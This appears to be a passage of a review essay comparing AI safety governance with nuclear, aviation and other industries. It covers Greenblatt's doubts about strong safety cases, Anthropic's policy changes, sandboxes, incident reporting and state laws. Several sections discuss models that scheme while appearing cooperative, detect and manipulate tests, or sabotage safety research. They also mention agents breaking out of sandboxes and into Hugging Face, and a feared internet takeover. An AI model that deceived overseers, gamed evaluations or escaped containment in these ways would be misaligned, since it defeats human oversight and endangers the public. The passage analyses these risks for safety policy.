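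In one of the works she reviews, the writer uses the Manhattan Project as a warning. Soviet spies got through the project's security, so the writer argues that AI developers should not rely on secrecy to keep rivals far enough behind that safety work can wait until just before they build very powerful AI. In many of the works, the writers also consider an international agency for AI like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and most of these writers stress that software would be much harder to monitor than nuclear material. Some propose controlling advanced computer chips instead, because chips are physical objects from a few suppliers.

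The review describes how researchers use nuclear history, but it can't establish that they have drawn the right lessons. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. Scholars blame the plan's failure on Cold War tension, national sovereignty, secrecy, domestic politics and Soviet suspicion that the plan would lock in American dominance. One failed plan isn't enough evidence to tell which of these problems an AI treaty would most need to avoid.

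### Greenblatt's doubts about safety cases

In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated a less than 20 percent chance that companies would manage to make strong safety cases if, within four years, they built AI that outperformed top human experts at virtually all work done on a computer.

He used "strong safety case" to mean a thorough argument that the company's work carried no more than a 0.25 percent risk, over its whole lifetime, of an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. He guessed that people would roughly accept that risk to avoid delaying the technology, and he had some sympathy for a limit of 1 percent. The 0.25 percent limit is hardly strict, since a 0.25 percent chance of killing half of the world's 8 billion people amounts to 10 million expected deaths.

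One obstacle was theft, because a company would have to protect its model against the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments. Greenblatt thought no company would manage that in four years. The other obstacle was scheming, in which a model hides aims of its own while appearing to cooperate. He thought tests were unlikely to rule this out. He could imagine lowering his estimate of the probability of scheming to about 3 percent if all the evidence turned out well, but he gave that outcome only about a 15 percent chance.

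The company would still have to cut the risk twelvefold to get from 3 percent to 0.25 percent. It might try control, meaning restrictions and monitoring that would stop even a scheming model from doing serious harm. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40 percent chance that a tenfold cut would be impossible without too great a burden. If the chances of good evidence (15 percent) and a tenfold cut (60 percent) are independent, the chance of getting both is about 9 percent. Even with both, the remaining risk would be 0.3 percent, slightly over the limit.

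These figures are one researcher's judgments, and the conclusion depends on them. Someone who put the risk from scheming at a quarter of that level would start from 0.75 percent and need only a threefold cut. Greenblatt estimates about a 75 percent chance that control could provide a fourfold cut.

He also expected that no company would pause until it had a strong safety case, because the pause might last many years and a company that paused alone would fall behind. He didn't want the more responsible companies to pause, because they could use their AI to reduce the danger from others. He therefore preferred plain risk assessments, and tests that could produce clear evidence of danger. He warned that researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't.

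Feakins and colleagues answer that this last warning describes bad safety cases, which engineers have long called "paper safety". For a good one, developers collect evidence about risk throughout development. This is a fair reply about how to write safety cases, but it doesn't answer his main argument, because better practice would not by itself protect a model from foreign governments or reveal hidden aims.

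### What has happened since

Greenblatt's four years end in January 2029, so his forecast about safety cases is still open. His expectation about competition already has some support. Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it dropped that language, which had implied a promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

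Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people had thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. The new policy recommends that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" for safety once their models reach certain levels of ability, but Anthropic does not commit to doing so unilaterally. It did commit to publishing a report on its overall risk every three to six months.

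Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then decided that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that an admission of unacceptable risk in a report would cause much less alarm than a pause. Outsiders can only partly check such reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the part of the February report it examined relied substantially on non-public evidence. In April, Anthropic gave the power to request outside reviews to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

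Greenblatt had also observed that few AI companies had ever said publicly that slowing down might be good. That changed in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI's abilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. OpenAI also supported slowing down, according to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026), although other forces were still pushing the industry to go faster.

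By Barkett and colleagues' test, Anthropic's record is mixed. It dropped the pause language because of competition, which suggests drift, but its call to slow down followed a serious incident, which suggests learning. The companies' public position has changed more than the competition between them has. The only step in Amodei's plan that Anthropic took alone was to give outside evaluators employee-like access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits for everyone, but still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

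### How AI differs from earlier technologies

Boilers cannot detect that they are being tested, but Anthropic warns that AI models may increasingly be able to detect tests and manipulate them. It adds that models may one day do much of the research behind their own risk assessments. A failure rate measured in tests is useful only if the system fails just as often when nobody is testing it. Failure statistics may therefore carry over to AI less well than the methods older industries use against opponents, such as limiting access, keeping logs and checking everyone's work. Nuclear plants, for example, plan for "design-basis threats", attacks that their defences must withstand.

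A safety demonstration normally covers a stated use, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot list all the ways it will be used. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through representative uses in detail, including ordinary ones, instead of only the worst imaginable cases. This would probably improve developers' lists of hazards, but the lists could still miss hazards from uses that nobody chose to study.

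Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a small fault can do a lot of damage. A model that harms someone once in 100 million conversations would harm about ten people a day if it had a billion conversations daily. Every copy has the same fault, so using several copies to check one another risks a common-cause failure. But a developer can repair all the copies it runs at once, which de Havilland could not do with its Comets. The developer loses that advantage if someone steals the model or if the developer has released it for anyone to download.

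Engineers have no agreed theory of how AI models fail. In aviation, a formula for crack growth let them use laboratory measurements to decide how often to inspect a wing. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that nothing comparable connects an AI model's test results to its behaviour in use. A safety limit can sometimes work without such a theory. The 1941 radium limit worked fairly well although nobody could explain how radiation caused cancer, but it was based on doses measured in people who were already injured. No one has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

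The most serious difference may be that the first large AI accident could be irreversible. Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in July might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People could recover from that, but Barkett and colleagues worry about a failure so large that nobody could recover from it or learn its cause. Learning from a technology in use depends on errors being small and reversible, so it would not work for such a failure. Reactor designers faced a milder version of this problem in 1947 and turned to worst-case analysis, which helped but was never complete. Experts disagree about how likely an irreversible AI accident is, and the history of other industries can't settle that.

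### AI as a safety researcher

One difference in AI's favour is that, unlike steam engines, it could help people investigate its own accidents. Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Bloomfield and Rushby also expect AI to become a key resource for understanding and reducing risk, and think language models could help engineers phrase the claims in a safety case consistently.

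Greenblatt had allowed for such help. He optimistically assumed one year with AI that tripled the pace of research and another with AI that made it ten times as fast, then halved the benefit for delays and other difficulties. That came to about six extra years of safety work. Most of that work would come from the faster AI, which might be scheming, so the company would also need to show that this AI was not sabotaging the research. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence once AI does much of the work behind risk assessments, because the AI might manipulate the results.

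Safety research may also speed up less than other work. Greenblatt thought its results might be harder to check than those of research on new abilities. A more capable model scores higher on a test of ability, but a good score on a safety test could come from a model that behaves well or from one that has learned to hide its faults. Some security work involves physical tasks or dealing with people, which AI could not easily take over.

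Suppose AI makes safety research three times as fast and work on new abilities ten times as fast. Each advance in ability would come with less than a third as much safety research as before, even though safety researchers were getting more done.

### Interim measures and their counterparts

Industries without good ways to assure safety often relied on simpler protections. Early reactor designers used distance from people, and the nearest equivalent for AI is running a model on a computer with no network connection. Most customers would find that model much less useful. A sandbox is more like a reactor's containment building, since it lets developers run a model close to valuable systems but must contain it. OpenAI's sandboxes failed to do so in July 2026. Regulators once approved reactors based partly on how much their containment leaked, and developers could similarly have outsiders try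 to break a sandbox before relying on it.

Developers can also limit how many people use a new model. Barkett and colleagues recommend that a company expand access only when it has positive evidence of safety, and that the people who can stop a release be independent of those who want to ship it. If access expands automatically unless someone proves danger, the burden of proof is on the worried engineer, as it was before the Challenger launch. A limited release reduces common harms in proportion to the reduction in users, but it does less to prevent a catastrophe that a single copy could cause.

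Nuclear liability law makes the operator responsible for an accident, usually up to a cap like the one in the Price-Anderson Act. One work in Hatz's review examines this law as a model for AI. Clear responsibility would spare victims a long dispute over whether the developer, the customer or another supplier was at fault. But a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, so liability is better suited to moderate harms than to the largest ones.

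Incident reporting probably transfers most easily, because it does not require a theory of how AI fails. Barkett and colleagues recommend copying American aviation's anonymous, no-fault reporting system. They also recommend copying its system of accident investigators, who are independent of the regulator and the industry and publish their findings in full. Another work that Hatz reviews advises developers to decide beforehand which events they must report, which would make embarrassing ones harder to explain away later.

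Companies can begin some of this without a law. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) found that industry groups had been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. Amodei's embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Bank supervisors have legal powers, though, whereas Anthropic gives its evaluators access voluntarily.

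### State laws before a catastrophe

Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic AI risk without waiting for a catastrophe. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for Illinois, on Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| State | In effect from | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
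| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

Most of the safety methods in older industries became compulsory only after people had died. Lawmakers could act earlier on AI partly because AI companies had already written safety frameworks. According to Williams and Freund, those frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York.

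None of the duties in the table requires a company to convince an official that a model is safe before releasing it. Özcan found in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that governments commonly define the acceptable level of risk for nuclear energy, aviation, food and drugs, and that developers must then show their products meet it. A company that writes its own framework, by contrast, largely chooses what level of risk is acceptable.

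The audits in Illinois may therefore matter most, since an auditor can at least check whether a company follows what it has published. The reporting deadlines should produce a record of smaller failures, which hospitals and regulators lacked when the Therac-25 began injuring patients. The penalties are modest. The maximum fine for a first violation of New York's law is $1 million, and the law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.
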